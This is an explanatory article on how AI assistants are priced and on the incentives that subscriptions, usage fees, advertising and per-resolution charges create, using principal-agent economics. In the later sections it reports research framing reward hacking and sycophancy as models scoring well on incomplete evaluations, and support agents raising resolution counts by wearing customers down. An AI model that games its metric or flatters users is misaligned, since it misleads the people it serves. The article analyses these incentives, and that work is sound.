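# Subscription and Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Assistants, and the Incentives They Create

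## How do people and companies pay for AI assistants?

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and answers questions, drafts text or carries out tasks such as writing code or arranging a refund. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are among the best known. Both run on large language models, which are systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text, and every reply uses computing that costs money. Many companies cover this cost with a monthly fee. Others charge for the computing a customer uses, sell advertising, or charge only when the assistant completes a task.

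All of these arrangements involve a provider, the company that runs the assistant; a payer, who covers the bill; and a user, who talks to the assistant. Someone who buys a monthly ChatGPT plan is both payer and user, and can cancel if the product disappoints. When an online shop puts Fin on its website, the shop is the payer and its customers are the users. Fin, made by the company long known as Intercom, is a support agent that answers customers' questions about orders and returns. A shopper who uses it did not choose it, sees no price and has no subscription to cancel. If Fin answers badly, the shopper suffers first, and the shop may learn of it only from a complaint.

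### Tokens, and what an answer costs

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. Whatever the user sends becomes input tokens, and the model produces its reply one output token at a time. Each output token takes another round of calculation on expensive chips. Engineers call this inference, as opposed to training, the earlier process that produced the model. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a marginal cost, meaning that each request adds to the total.

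Serving one more customer with earlier software cost almost nothing, so companies could charge a fee per user (or "seat") without measuring how much each person used it. Gupta (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* that AI products are different because running the model (inference) costs money and some customers use far more of it than others. This lowers gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a product. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a median gross margin of 80% for ordinary subscription software. According to ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), an investment firm's survey of software executives, the average for AI products was 45% in 2025 and is projected to be 53% in 2026.

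The cost of serving a user depends heavily on what that user does. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reports an estimate by the researchers Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze that a user of free ChatGPT costs OpenAI about $5 a year in inference. By contrast, a single test task costs $26.54 on a leading Anthropic model at its most thorough setting, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The second figure is the price to a customer rather than Anthropic's own expense, but the gap is still large. Much of it comes from how much the model writes. It produced 275 million output tokens over the whole test, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Agents, which are assistants that work through many steps by themselves, also use more tokens. ICONIQ's *AI Economics is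 a Design Problem* puts multi-step work at 5 to 30 times the tokens of a simple chat. One company in the firm's survey report budgeted ten cents a run for a process that ended up costing more than $1.50 as its agents retried and corrected themselves.

Even the cost of a single token varies. *SnowballCost* (2026), a study of extremely long answers, treats the provider's cost as server time, which gives a simple formula for profit when the provider charges by the output token:

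profit = T × (r × q − k)

Here T is a length of time in seconds, r is the revenue per output token, q is the average number of output tokens the server produces per second, and k is the cost of running the server for one second. The provider loses money whenever q falls below k/r. A server can keep q above that level by handling many requests together, but q may fall below it when the server is slowly generating a few very long answers, even though the customer pays the same for every token.

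### The ways of charging

A flat subscription charges a fixed fee per period, regardless of use. Vendors often sell office software with a built-in assistant this way. Gupta found Microsoft 365 plans that include the Copilot assistant listed at $18 to $32 per user per month in September 2026. Usually an employer pays and its employees use the software. Microsoft collects the same fee for an employee who opens Copilot every hour as for one who never does, though the first costs far more to serve.

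Many providers therefore cap use. ChatGPT Plus, the plan an ordinary paying customer is likely to have, cost $20 a month in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* in January 2026, and CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* still listed that price in October. Heavier users can choose from three Pro plans at $100, $200 or $500. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, each Pro plan has an allowance that resets after a time, and a subscriber who uses it up for one model can wait, switch to another model or, for some features, buy extra credits. Two similar requests may use different amounts of the allowance, depending on the model, how much text it processes, how much it reasons and which tools it uses. The fastest mode uses the allowance at eight times the standard rate. OpenAI can also change the allowance without changing the price. In autumn 2026 it kept the middle Pro plan at $200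 but reduced the use included, saying that its models had become more efficient.

Usage-based pricing has no fixed fee and charges for each unit consumed, such as a token, a credit or an action. Software developers commonly buy access to models this way through an API, a connection that lets their own programs call the model. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the November price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a developer who sends a 2,000-token document and gets back a 500-token summary pays 1.6 cents for the document and 2 cents for the summary. Both rates are four times the median for comparable models, which Artificial Analysis puts at $2 and $10. Credits are units defined by the provider, which also decides how many each kind of work uses, so customers who pay in credits know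 their budget more precisely than how much work it will cover.

With advertising, the user pays little or nothing and an advertiser pays for the user's attention. ChatGPT shows labelled ads beneath its answers to people on the free tier and on Go, an $8 plan, so OpenAI earns money from both Go subscribers and the advertisers who reach them. Rijo reports that the largest advertising account with public figures paid $1.72 a click, while Osmundson (2026), in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*, found advertisers paying between $3 and $22. Commission is similar, but the merchant pays the provider a share of a completed sale instead of a fee for the click. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes the ads as a way to help fund the cheap tiers. So far, ads fall well short of funding those tiers alone, if Kaiser and Schulze are right that a free user brings in about $1 a year.

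Under outcome-based pricing, the provider charges only when the system records a defined result, typically a resolution, meaning a conversation recorded as settled by the AI agent without a human. The shop in the earlier example pays $0.99 for each result, with a minimum of 50 a month, according to Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*. Conversations that end with no billable result cost the shop nothing, but they still use computing, and the provider has to recover that expense from the successful ones. Rike and Buchanan report that when Fin launched at $0.99, its makers expected each resolution to cost them $1.21. They illustrate how the resolution rate affects this cost with an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month at ten cents each. Each resolution costs the provider 25 cents if the agent resolves 40% of the conversations, but 40 cents if it resolves 25%.

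Companies mix these methods in their price lists. On the same page, Fin lists outcomes at $0.99 each, a helpdesk for human staff from $29 per seat per month, and another tool that runs on credits at one cent each.

### How common each one is

That mixing makes the methods hard to count. Gupta tried to count them by reading public pricing pages in September 2026, and published the results in October. The core of the sample was the AI 50, Forbes magazine's list of leading AI companies. Gupta counted OpenAI and Anthropic twice each, once for the consumer app and once for the API, which made 52 products. Twenty-nine had visible prices, and Gupta sorted these by the main thing a typical buyer pays for.

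| Main way of charging | Products, of 29 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription with a usage cap | 16 | Midjourney (images) |
| Usage, billed afterwards | 7 | Cohere (language models) |
| Usage, drawn from a prepaid balance | 2 | OpenAI's API |
| Fee per seat, plus a charge for extra use | 2 | Cursor (coding) |
| Flat fee per seat | 1 | Speak (language lessons) |
| Outcome-based | 1 | Sierra (customer service) |

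The lead of capped subscriptions looks solid. Several products could fit either of two categories, but capped subscriptions stayed first under every defensible assignment Gupta tried, with a share between 41% and 65%. The count of one outcome-priced product is less reliable, because 23 of the 52 products publish no prices. Twelve of those 23 ask visitors to book a demonstration or contact a salesperson, and outsiders don't know what the resulting contracts contain. The percentages also exclude Fin and the support agents sold by Salesforce and Zendesk, all of which Gupta classifies as charging by outcome. None of them was on the Forbes list, so Gupta put them in a separate, hand-picked group. The classification also has no category for advertising, which a price list would not reveal, although OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports ad sales running at $1 billion a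 year and more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users.

The coding also calls for caution because Gupta designed the categories and did the main coding alone. A second coder reviewed 15 of the 75 products in the full data set, and the two agreed on the category for 8 of the 11 with visible prices. Gupta also works at Stripe, a payments and billing company whose customers may include many of the sampled firms. The study excludes Stripe and relies on public pages, but outsiders cannot yet check the data because Stripe has not yet approved their release.

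The 2026 brief *AI Pricing*, from the consultancy Bain, reports a higher share of outcome-based pricing. It covers AI companies and older software firms that had added a separate charge for AI, about 200 businesses by Gupta's account. Roughly 10% charged for outcomes, 35% for effort, such as tokens or credits, and 55% for output, meaning a finished piece of work. Bain distinguishes output from outcome by who bears the risk of poor quality. A seller that charges for output is paid for a recommended sales lead even if the lead is worthless, while one that charges for outcomes is paid only if the lead proves to be qualified. The brief also separately supports Gupta's main result, since about four in five sellers offered a fixed amount of capacity with no refund for what went unused.

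ICONIQ found even more outcome pricing. It surveyed roughly 300 executives at software companies building AI products in the second quarter of 2026, and 23% reported using outcome pricing, up from 18% six months before. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* reports that 57% used subscriptions and 42% used consumption pricing. These three shares alone total 122% because companies could name more than one method. The average company used 1.7.

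This probably explains much of the disagreement. A firm that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions but has one outcome-based contract counts as a subscription business in Gupta's table and appears under both headings in ICONIQ's. Gupta mentions a survey of 148 start-up founders that also counted any mention of a method, and it found outcome-based pricing at 24%, almost the same as ICONIQ. Executives can also report private contracts, which don't appear on pricing pages. And people use the word "outcome" loosely. Bain warns that some pricing sold under that name depends on outputs, and Gupta's own categories have the same problem. They count Salesforce's agent as outcome-priced because it charges per conversation, but a customer would owe that charge whether or not the conversation helped anybody.

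Probably a tenth of AI companies or fewer charge mainly for outcomes, while perhaps a quarter use outcomes somewhere in their pricing. Gupta and Bain both find that outcome-based pricing is established only in customer support. Some investors expect it to become much more common. Jake Saper of the venture firm Emergence Capital told Hoffman (2026), in *AI Is changing the price of work*, that the history of technology "will bend towards outcomes-based pricing".

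### The numbers that providers watch

Providers track what their income depends on. Engagement is how often and how long people use a product, measured in messages a day or minutes a visit, and more of it gives a company that sells advertising more places to put ads. Subscription businesses depend on retention, which is whether customers keep coming back or renewing. The two often rise together, but someone who opens an assistant only a few times a year might still renew for a decade because they find it invaluable at tax time.

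Under outcome-based pricing, a recorded measure called the outcome metric triggers payment. This metric is distinct from the result the payer wants. The shop wants its customer's problem solved, while Fin's billing rule is based on the customer asking for no further help after the last answer. The two hopefully coincide most of the time, but Rike and Buchanan point out that this kind of rule can fail to distinguish a customer who gives up in frustration from a satisfied one.

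Gaming means raising the outcome metric without producing the result it is meant to measure, for example by making it hard to reach a human. A team can do this unintentionally if it tries ten versions of a support agent and keeps the one with the most recorded resolutions, because that version may be the one that is best at getting customers to give up.

People and companies may pay for AI assistants by the month of access, the token, the click or the resolved conversation. Hoffman writes that economic units "matter because they set incentives."

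## Why does the way a provider is paid change what it delivers?

A shop that pays for an AI support agent can read the conversations and count the resolutions, but it usually can't see which language model wrote a particular answer, how long the model reasoned, or how much testing the provider did before release. A provider that quietly cuts back on any of these saves money, while the shop and its customers get worse answers.

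Economists call this temptation moral hazard. It arises when the payer cannot see what the provider does, and it covers overcharging as well as skimping. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI service to summarise medical records. The user wants the strongest model for such a sensitive job, but the provider saves money by running a weaker one, and the user cannot directly tell which was used.

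### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the problem a mathematical form that economists still use. They call the two sides the principal and the agent, but "payer" and "provider" avoid confusion with AI agents. The payer sees only a result, which depends on both the provider's effort and luck, so the contract can base payment only on the result.

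One of Holmström's examples is a repairman who looks after a machine. The owner can see how long the machine runs before it breaks down, but that depends on luck as well as on the repairman's care. If the owner could observe the care, the best contract would be a fixed wage for a set amount of it, since the owner in this example can bear bad luck more easily than the repairman. Because the owner can't observe it, the repairman would take no care under a fixed wage with no conditions, so the wage has to rise with the time the machine keeps running. In the paper's numerical version, the repairman then takes half as much care as when the owner can observe it, the machine runs half as long on average, and the paper's measure of joint welfare falls from 0.75 to about 0.56.

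Holmström also proved that any further information about the provider's effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. A shop that knew which model had answered each question could write a better contract than one that knew only the number of resolutions. The proof assumes the provider makes only one kind of effort, but most jobs have several parts.

### Paying for part of the job

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores to illustrate the difficulty. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Both could be right, because incentive pay affects what people attend to as well as how hard they work. If two tasks compete for the same hours, raising the reward for one means people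 give up more by spending time on the other.

The engineers who build a support agent face a similar choice about how to spend their time. When the shop pays per resolution, the provider earns more if they spend a week raising the resolution rate. Getting the agent to admit when it is unsure may earn the provider nothing, and could even reduce the number of resolutions it is paid for.

A metric can also reward things the payer doesn't want. George Baker analysed this problem in a 1992 paper, and his *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is the gap between the actions a measure rewards and the actions the payer values. Risk is how much the measure moves for reasons outside the provider's control.

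The American bank Wells Fargo shows how bad distortion can get. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recounts how the bank rewarded branch managers for selling existing customers more products and measured their performance daily. As sales goals tightened, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, but the penalties came to $185 million, and thousands of employees lost or left their jobs.

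### A worked example

Holmström's lecture sketches a small model of this kind of manipulation, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a general solution. Suppose the provider of a support agent can put effort into real help, a, or into gaming, g, such as hiding the button that connects a customer to a human. The effort costs the provider

cost = (a² + g²)/2

so each extra unit of either costs more than the last. The payer values each unit of help at 1 and gaming at nothing, but cannot measure help separately. The only metric available is

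metric = a + 2g

which means that a unit of gaming raises the metric twice as much as a unit of help. If the payer pays b for each unit of the metric, the provider earns

profit = b(a + 2g) − (a² + g²)/2

The provider will increase each kind of effort until the last unit costs as much as it earns. For help, the last unit costs a and earns b, so a = b. For gaming, it costs g and earns 2b, so g = 2b. The total surplus is the value of the help minus the cost of all the effort. The payment itself drops out, because it only moves money from one side to the other:

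surplus = a − (a² + g²)/2 = b − 2.5b²

Without gaming, the best arrangement would be one unit of help, for a surplus of 0.5. With this metric, the best rate is b = 0.2, and the surplus is only 0.1. So even when the payer chooses the best rate, the two sides lose four-fifths of the possible surplus because the metric is distorted.

Suppose the payer instead sets b = 1, because a unit of help is worth 1. The provider then supplies the ideal amount of help, but also two units of gaming. The metric comes to 5, so the payer pays 5 for help worth 1. The provider spends 2.5 on effort and keeps the other 2.5. Together they are 1.5 worse off than without a contract. An upfront fee could shift this loss between them but couldn't remove it.

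This is because help grows in proportion to the rate, while the cost of effort grows with the square of the rate, and gaming makes up four-fifths of that cost. The help is worth more than the total effort costs until the rate reaches b = 0.4. Above that, the payer would do better to offer no incentive.

A metric that is harder to game greatly raises both the best rate and the surplus. If a unit of gaming adds k to the metric instead of 2, the best rate is 1/(1 + k²) and the surplus is half that rate.

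| What a unit of gaming adds to the metric | Best rate | Surplus at the best rate | Surplus if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Strong incentives are safe only in the last two rows, where gaming is a poor way to raise the metric. A shop might move to a lower row by waiting a week before counting a conversation as resolved, which gives customers who gave up time to come back and complain.

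Gibbons separates a metric's scale from its alignment, which is how closely the actions it rewards match the ones the payer values. Scale is easy to correct by changing the rate, but no rate corrects poor alignment. If the metric were 2a + 4g, for instance, the payer could halve the rate and get exactly the same result. Gibbons also cites Baker's warning that a metric can track value closely and still be a bad thing to pay for. Resolutions and customer satisfaction might both rise in a week of easy questions, for example, but the payer couldn't tell from this what the provider would do to earn more resolutions.

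### Who bears the risk

Paying for results also exposes the provider to problems it doesn't control. If a shop changes its returns policy without updating its website, more customers will be confused and the agent will resolve fewer conversations, however good it is. The shop bears that loss under a flat subscription, since it still pays the fee, but outcome-based pricing shifts much of it to the provider, which still has to pay for the computing behind the failed conversations.

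A provider that dislikes uncertain income will charge for accepting it. The standard formula, which both Gibbons and Holmström derive, leaves out gaming and gives the best rate as

b = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is how strongly the provider dislikes risk, σ² is the variance in the metric due to luck, and c″ is how quickly the cost of additional effort rises. If the provider doesn't mind risk, or there is no risk, the best rate b is 1. If rσ² and c″ both equal 1, the best rate is 0.5. The provider's charge for bearing the risk is rσ²b²/2, so halving the rate cuts the charge to a quarter. In the same example, a rate of 1 would make the charge 0.5, which equals the two sides' entire potential gain from the provider's effort.

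Dislike of risk probably matters less for a large AI company than for a repairman. Gibbons suggests that it may be less important between firms than for individuals. Unlike a start-up with three customers, a provider with thousands can also average out good and bad luck across them.

Uncertainty can also make payment by results more attractive. Prendergast (2000), in *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives*, argues that when firms know what a worker should do, they can assign the tasks and check that the worker does them. When they don't know, they leave the decisions to the worker and pay for output. Prendergast finds that this explains parts of the evidence better than the standard model does. A shop that can't say in advance how an agent should handle each complaint is in a similar position, and it may accept a higher price if it pays only for results.

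### When a fixed fee works better

In the worked example, the provider can spend time on gaming without having less time to help. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when one task does take time from another, a fixed fee can beat any payment for results.

One example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without either is worth nothing to the owner. The builder is willing to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus. Under a fixed fee, the builder gains nothing by favouring one task over the other, so will divide those hours as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on care. The builder then spends every hour on speed, and the renovation becomes worthless. The best bonus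 is therefore zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk at all.

The result is extreme because the example's assumptions are extreme. A real builder with some pride in the work won't abandon it for a small bonus, and a rushed house is usually worth something. But the argument also assumes that the builder will do decent work for a flat fee, and that assumption matters for AI companies. The argument fails if a provider on a fixed fee would do as little as possible.

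Holmström draws two practical lessons from this work. A payer who wants more of something hard to measure can either reward it directly, using whatever poor measure exists, or reduce the rewards for whatever competes with it. And even a perfectly accurate measure may not be worth basing payment on if it captures only part of the job.

The evidence on incentives tied to measured results is mixed. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of the 56 schools they examined, after a federal law had put schools under pressure to raise scores. But Gibbons cites a study of a company that installs car windscreens, where output rose after the company switched from salaries to pay per windscreen. Gibbons considers the job unusual because it is so narrow and easy to monitor.

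Many companies seem to take these differences into account. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examines incentive contracts for car dealership managers. The firms appeared to base the main bonus on their best available measure, judged by its risk, its distortion and how easily a manager could manipulate it. By the same reasoning, payment by results suits password resets, where the customer can either log in or not, much better than it suits debt advice.

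### From revenue to the model's behaviour

In these models, the provider is a single person who sees a price and decides what to do. But an AI company has many employees, and its product's behaviour comes largely from training. Revenue affects the product's answers only indirectly. The need for revenue shapes the company's targets, staff test products against those targets, and the results can influence the signals used in training.

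OpenAI's case provides some evidence about the early steps. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes OpenAI as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and raise billions of dollars for staff, chips and data centres. *OpenAI missed internal targets for weekly active users and revenue* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that the company aimed for a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and missed both that goal and its revenue target for the year. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, worried that slow growth could leave it unable to pay for future computing.

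Executives turn this kind of pressure into numerical targets for employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

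A target like this is a metric too, and it counts people who open ChatGPT whether or not it helps them. It also has a threshold and a deadline. Holmström warns in his lecture that a salesperson with a monthly quota may delay sales once this month's bonus is safe or out of reach, to get a head start on the next one. A constant payment per sale avoids this because every sale is worth the same. So Fin's flat price per result has an advantage over a bonus for reaching some number of resolutions, though the provider can still game what counts as a result.

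In a product test, a team shows two versions of an assistant to different groups of users and compares the numbers it cares about. If the team always releases the version that brings more people back, the product can change in ways nobody intended, as can happen when a support agent is chosen for its resolution count.

Training can have a similar effect. Developers often train a model against a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's analysis here, with the developer in the payer's place and the AI model in the provider's. An answer has many qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. In their formula, the model gives each unmeasured quality a weight of

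(1 − λ) × its true importance

where λ is how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real aims. If λ is 0.5, an unmeasured quality gets half the weight it should. Wang and Huang prove that under their assumptions the model will put too little effort into unmeasured qualities, whatever the training method. They use this to explain reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training or test measure without doing the intended task. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is one of their examples: if raters can't distinguish a pleasing wrong answer from an uncomfortable right one, the reward model will give too much weight to pleasing people.

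They expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs that might go wrong together, and 20 tools make 190. Unless spending on evaluation keeps up, developers will check a shrinking share of what matters. But the proof establishes only that there will be some distortion, which may be small where λ is small. It also doesn't show that commercial pressure causes the gaps in the evaluation, since a company could choose its training signals without considering revenue and still leave important qualities out.

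The provider can also change what users get without retraining the model. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen discuss a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the decline to two changes: the model now set the length of its own reasoning, and its default effort was set to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat the episode as preliminary evidence that AI agents behave as if they were maximising their provider's profit. That seems too strong, since the changes also made responses faster, which many users want. But the episode does show that a provider can easily reduce the computing used for each answer.

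Revenue can also affect the quality of each plan. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a monopoly provider that chooses the answer quality, advertising and price of every plan. Advertising can make it profitable to offer useful service to people who would otherwise get none. But when a menu includes both ad-free plans and plans with some advertising, the middle plans get worse. Premium subscribers then have a less attractive plan to fall back on, so the provider can charge them more for the same service.

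### What can break the link

Competition is the most obvious check, because a payer who can switch doesn't have to accept bad service, but it only protects qualities that people notice when they choose. Someone can tell within minutes whether an assistant is friendly, but may take months to learn that its tax advice was wrong. Competition can even strengthen the link between revenue and behaviour. In his "Code Orange", a response to competitors, Turley complained that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users.

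A provider that expects to keep its customers for years has more to lose from disappointing them. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), the provider shows an ad only if the immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of keeping that user ad-free, and only to users who are less sensitive to ads. Reputation can also support promises that no court could enforce. Gibbons explains that these promises hold as long as both sides value the relationship more than what they could gain by breaking them. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) adds that better objective metrics can make the relationship more valuable, which sometimes makes it worthwhile to rely more on the payer's own judgement. A shop might therefore pay for an assistant partly by resolutions and partly on its own reading of the conversations.

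Professional norms matter too. Holmström notes that people may feel a moral dislike of manipulation, which the worked example can represent as a higher cost of gaming. If gaming costs the provider four times as much, the best rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the surplus from 0.1 to 0.25, even though the metric is no better. Engineers who refuse to hide the button for reaching a human can therefore make it safer for a shop to pay for results.

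Finally, a company can commit itself in public. Ji and colleagues report that OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, while *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* describes Anthropic as strictly ad-free. Anyone who uses Claude can see whether it shows ads, but outsiders have a much harder time checking whether ad revenue has affected ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's promise therefore depends more on its staff keeping to it when the company is short of money.

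## What does a flat subscription reward?

A flat fee stays the same however much a subscriber uses the assistant, so a provider can make more money from an existing subscriber by keeping them longer or spending less on serving them. The provider's ideal subscriber values the assistant enough to renew but doesn't use it much.

### Three users of a $20 plan

Cursor is a coding assistant that relies partly on other companies' models. According to its *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025), $20 at those companies' list prices covered about 225 typical requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or about 9 cents each. Suppose a provider sells unlimited use for $20 a month and each request costs it 9 cents. The cancellation rates below are invented, on the assumption that people who use an assistant more are less likely to cancel.

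| User | Requests a month | Cost to provider | Monthly margin | Chance of cancelling each month | Margin over the whole subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | $1.80 | $18.20 | 20% | $91 |
| Typical | 100 | $9 | $11 | 5% | $220 |
| Heavy | 600 | $54 | −$34 | 2% | −$1,700 |

A subscriber with a 5% chance of cancelling each month stays for 20 months on average, so the last column is the monthly margin divided by the cancellation rate.

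The provider earns the most per month from the light user, but earns more over the whole subscription from the typical user, who stays four times as long. It would be better off without the heavy user, on whom it loses more money the longer that user stays. But if the light user forgets about the subscription and is no more likely to cancel than the typical user, the total margin on the light user rises to $364, the highest of the three.

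With the same numbers, switching to a model that costs half as much per request raises the provider's monthly margin on the typical user from $11 to $15.50. The provider gains overall unless the worse answers push that user's monthly chance of cancelling above about 7%. If users can't detect the drop in quality, almost all of the savings become profit. Doctors who receive a fixed sum per patient face a similar temptation to skimp on care.

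### Customers who keep paying

Gyms sold flat subscriptions long before AI companies did. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) tracked 7,752 members of three New England health clubs, using billing records and the cards that staff swiped at each visit. At the two more expensive clubs, people could pay $70 to $85 a month, buy a year for the price of ten months, or buy ten visits for $100.

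The main comparison covers 866 people who chose the monthly contract without a large subsidy from an employer. In their first six months they went about 4.4 times a month and paid $17.27 a visit, when the pass would have cost $10 a visit. Four in five would have saved money with the pass. Over a whole membership, they spent an average of $1,423, which was $614 more than they would have spent with the pass.

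Some people might choose a flat fee in the hope that free visits will get them to exercise, but that doesn't explain why they were so slow to cancel. On average, more than two months passed between a member's last visit and the cancellation. Monthly members were also 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, even though they were paying extra for the right to leave at any time. Their contracts renewed automatically, while annual contracts expired. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about both exercising and cancelling. In a small survey at a shopping mall, gym users predicted 9.5 visits a month, more than twice what members in the data managed.

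Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used card replacements to measure how much of a company's revenue comes from this kind of delay. When a bank replaces a card, the customer usually has to give the new details to each subscription service, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it. They used records from a large American card network for ten services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to normal, which suggests that people hadn't simply moved to another card.

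To estimate the effect on revenue, Einav and colleagues modelled subscribers who only sometimes think about whether to renew. They estimate that the average subscriber makes an active choice in about 18% of months. This inertia raises sellers' revenue by an average of 87%, with a range from 14% to 230%, compared with what they would earn if every subscriber made an active choice every month. At the service with the largest effect, people stayed for 14.2 months, while attentive customers would have left after 3.9. In a second model, where people notice the charge but find cancelling a nuisance, the average increase is about 120%.

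These estimates are probably somewhat high. They assume that people who cancel never come back, though about a fifth of those who left for two months or more returned during the study. They also assume the number of sign-ups stays fixed, but Einav and colleagues cite an experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people subscribed when the subscription would renew automatically, apparently because some knew they would forget to cancel.

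Neither study covers AI assistants, and the card data end in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Opening an assistant is much easier than going to a gym, so people may be better at predicting how much they will use one. But a $20 charge on a card statement is just as easy to overlook. The studies make it likely that some AI revenue comes from people who have stopped using the product, but they don't show how much.

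### When heavy users became too expensive

Light users' fees can cover the cost of heavy users as long as heavy users are few and their requests are cheap to serve. Agents upset this balance by making requests more expensive. If they raised the cost of every request fivefold, the low end of ICONIQ's estimate for multi-step work, the typical user in the example would cost $45 a month to serve, and the provider would lose $25 a month on them.

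Cursor's $20 plan used to allow 500 requests a month, with each request to a Sonnet model counting as two, but the hardest requests came to cost about ten times as much as simple ones. In June 2025, Cursor replaced the limit with $20 of use at the model companies' list prices. It also advertised "unlimited usage" without making clear that this applied only to Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model based on available capacity. Some customers got unexpected bills, and within three weeks Cursor apologised and offered refunds.

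GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the Copilot in Microsoft's office software, went through the same change in 2026. In April, GitHub stopped accepting new individual subscribers for its paid plans, tightened its limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the $10 plan. It said that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than a subscriber's monthly fee. In late April, a week later, GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, and that it had been absorbing much of the extra cost of the longer sessions. On 1 June it moved to credits based on tokens. The $10 plan kept its price and now includes $10 of credits. Sign-ups began to reopen later that month, and GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) told subscribers to expect prompts to upgrade as they approached their limits.

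Model developers have tightened their plans too. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that in May Anthropic brought back support for outside agent tools on its paid Claude plans but put their use on a separate credit meter. In August, Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported that OpenAI was restoring five-hour limits for Plus subscribers on Codex, its coding agent, and Work, its tool for office tasks.

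In late November, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) reported a larger change, that the two products would share one allowance from December. Until then, someone who had used up their Codex allowance could still take a hard problem to ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI measures the shared allowance in tokens instead of messages, and its quick Instant chat doesn't count towards it. OpenAI expects most people to reach their limits less often but hasn't revealed how large the allowance is.

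The first reactions were bad. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI had also corrected what it called a "billing mistake" in how it counted use of GPT-6.2. Subscribers could now reach their limit up to 40% faster, so an allowance that used to last seven hours might last only five. The title quotes one subscriber's complaint about a five-hour allowance, which shows how quickly an allowance can be used but not how common that is.

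In most of these cases, the company kept the monthly price the same but changed what subscribers get for it. This is effectively a price rise for anyone who reaches the limit, but makes no difference to someone who rarely uses the product. It also makes competing plans harder to compare.

### Cost control and suspected cuts in quality

The announcements describe many cost controls. Companies capped use, removed expensive models from cheap plans and sent some requests to whichever model had spare capacity. For a while, GitHub told Copilot subscribers who reached their weekly limit that they could continue only with automatic model selection. It later ended a separate arrangement that let people who had run out of requests continue on a cheaper model.

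Many users suspect that providers also reduce quality without telling anyone. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collects complaints from one week in August on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, including accusations of "silent model swaps" and usage limits that "cannot be trusted". The AI Downside aims to document the downsides of AI, and it picked out angry comments from people who couldn't see which model had answered them. An assistant can also seem worse because the user has moved on to harder work or a long conversation has filled up with irrelevant text.

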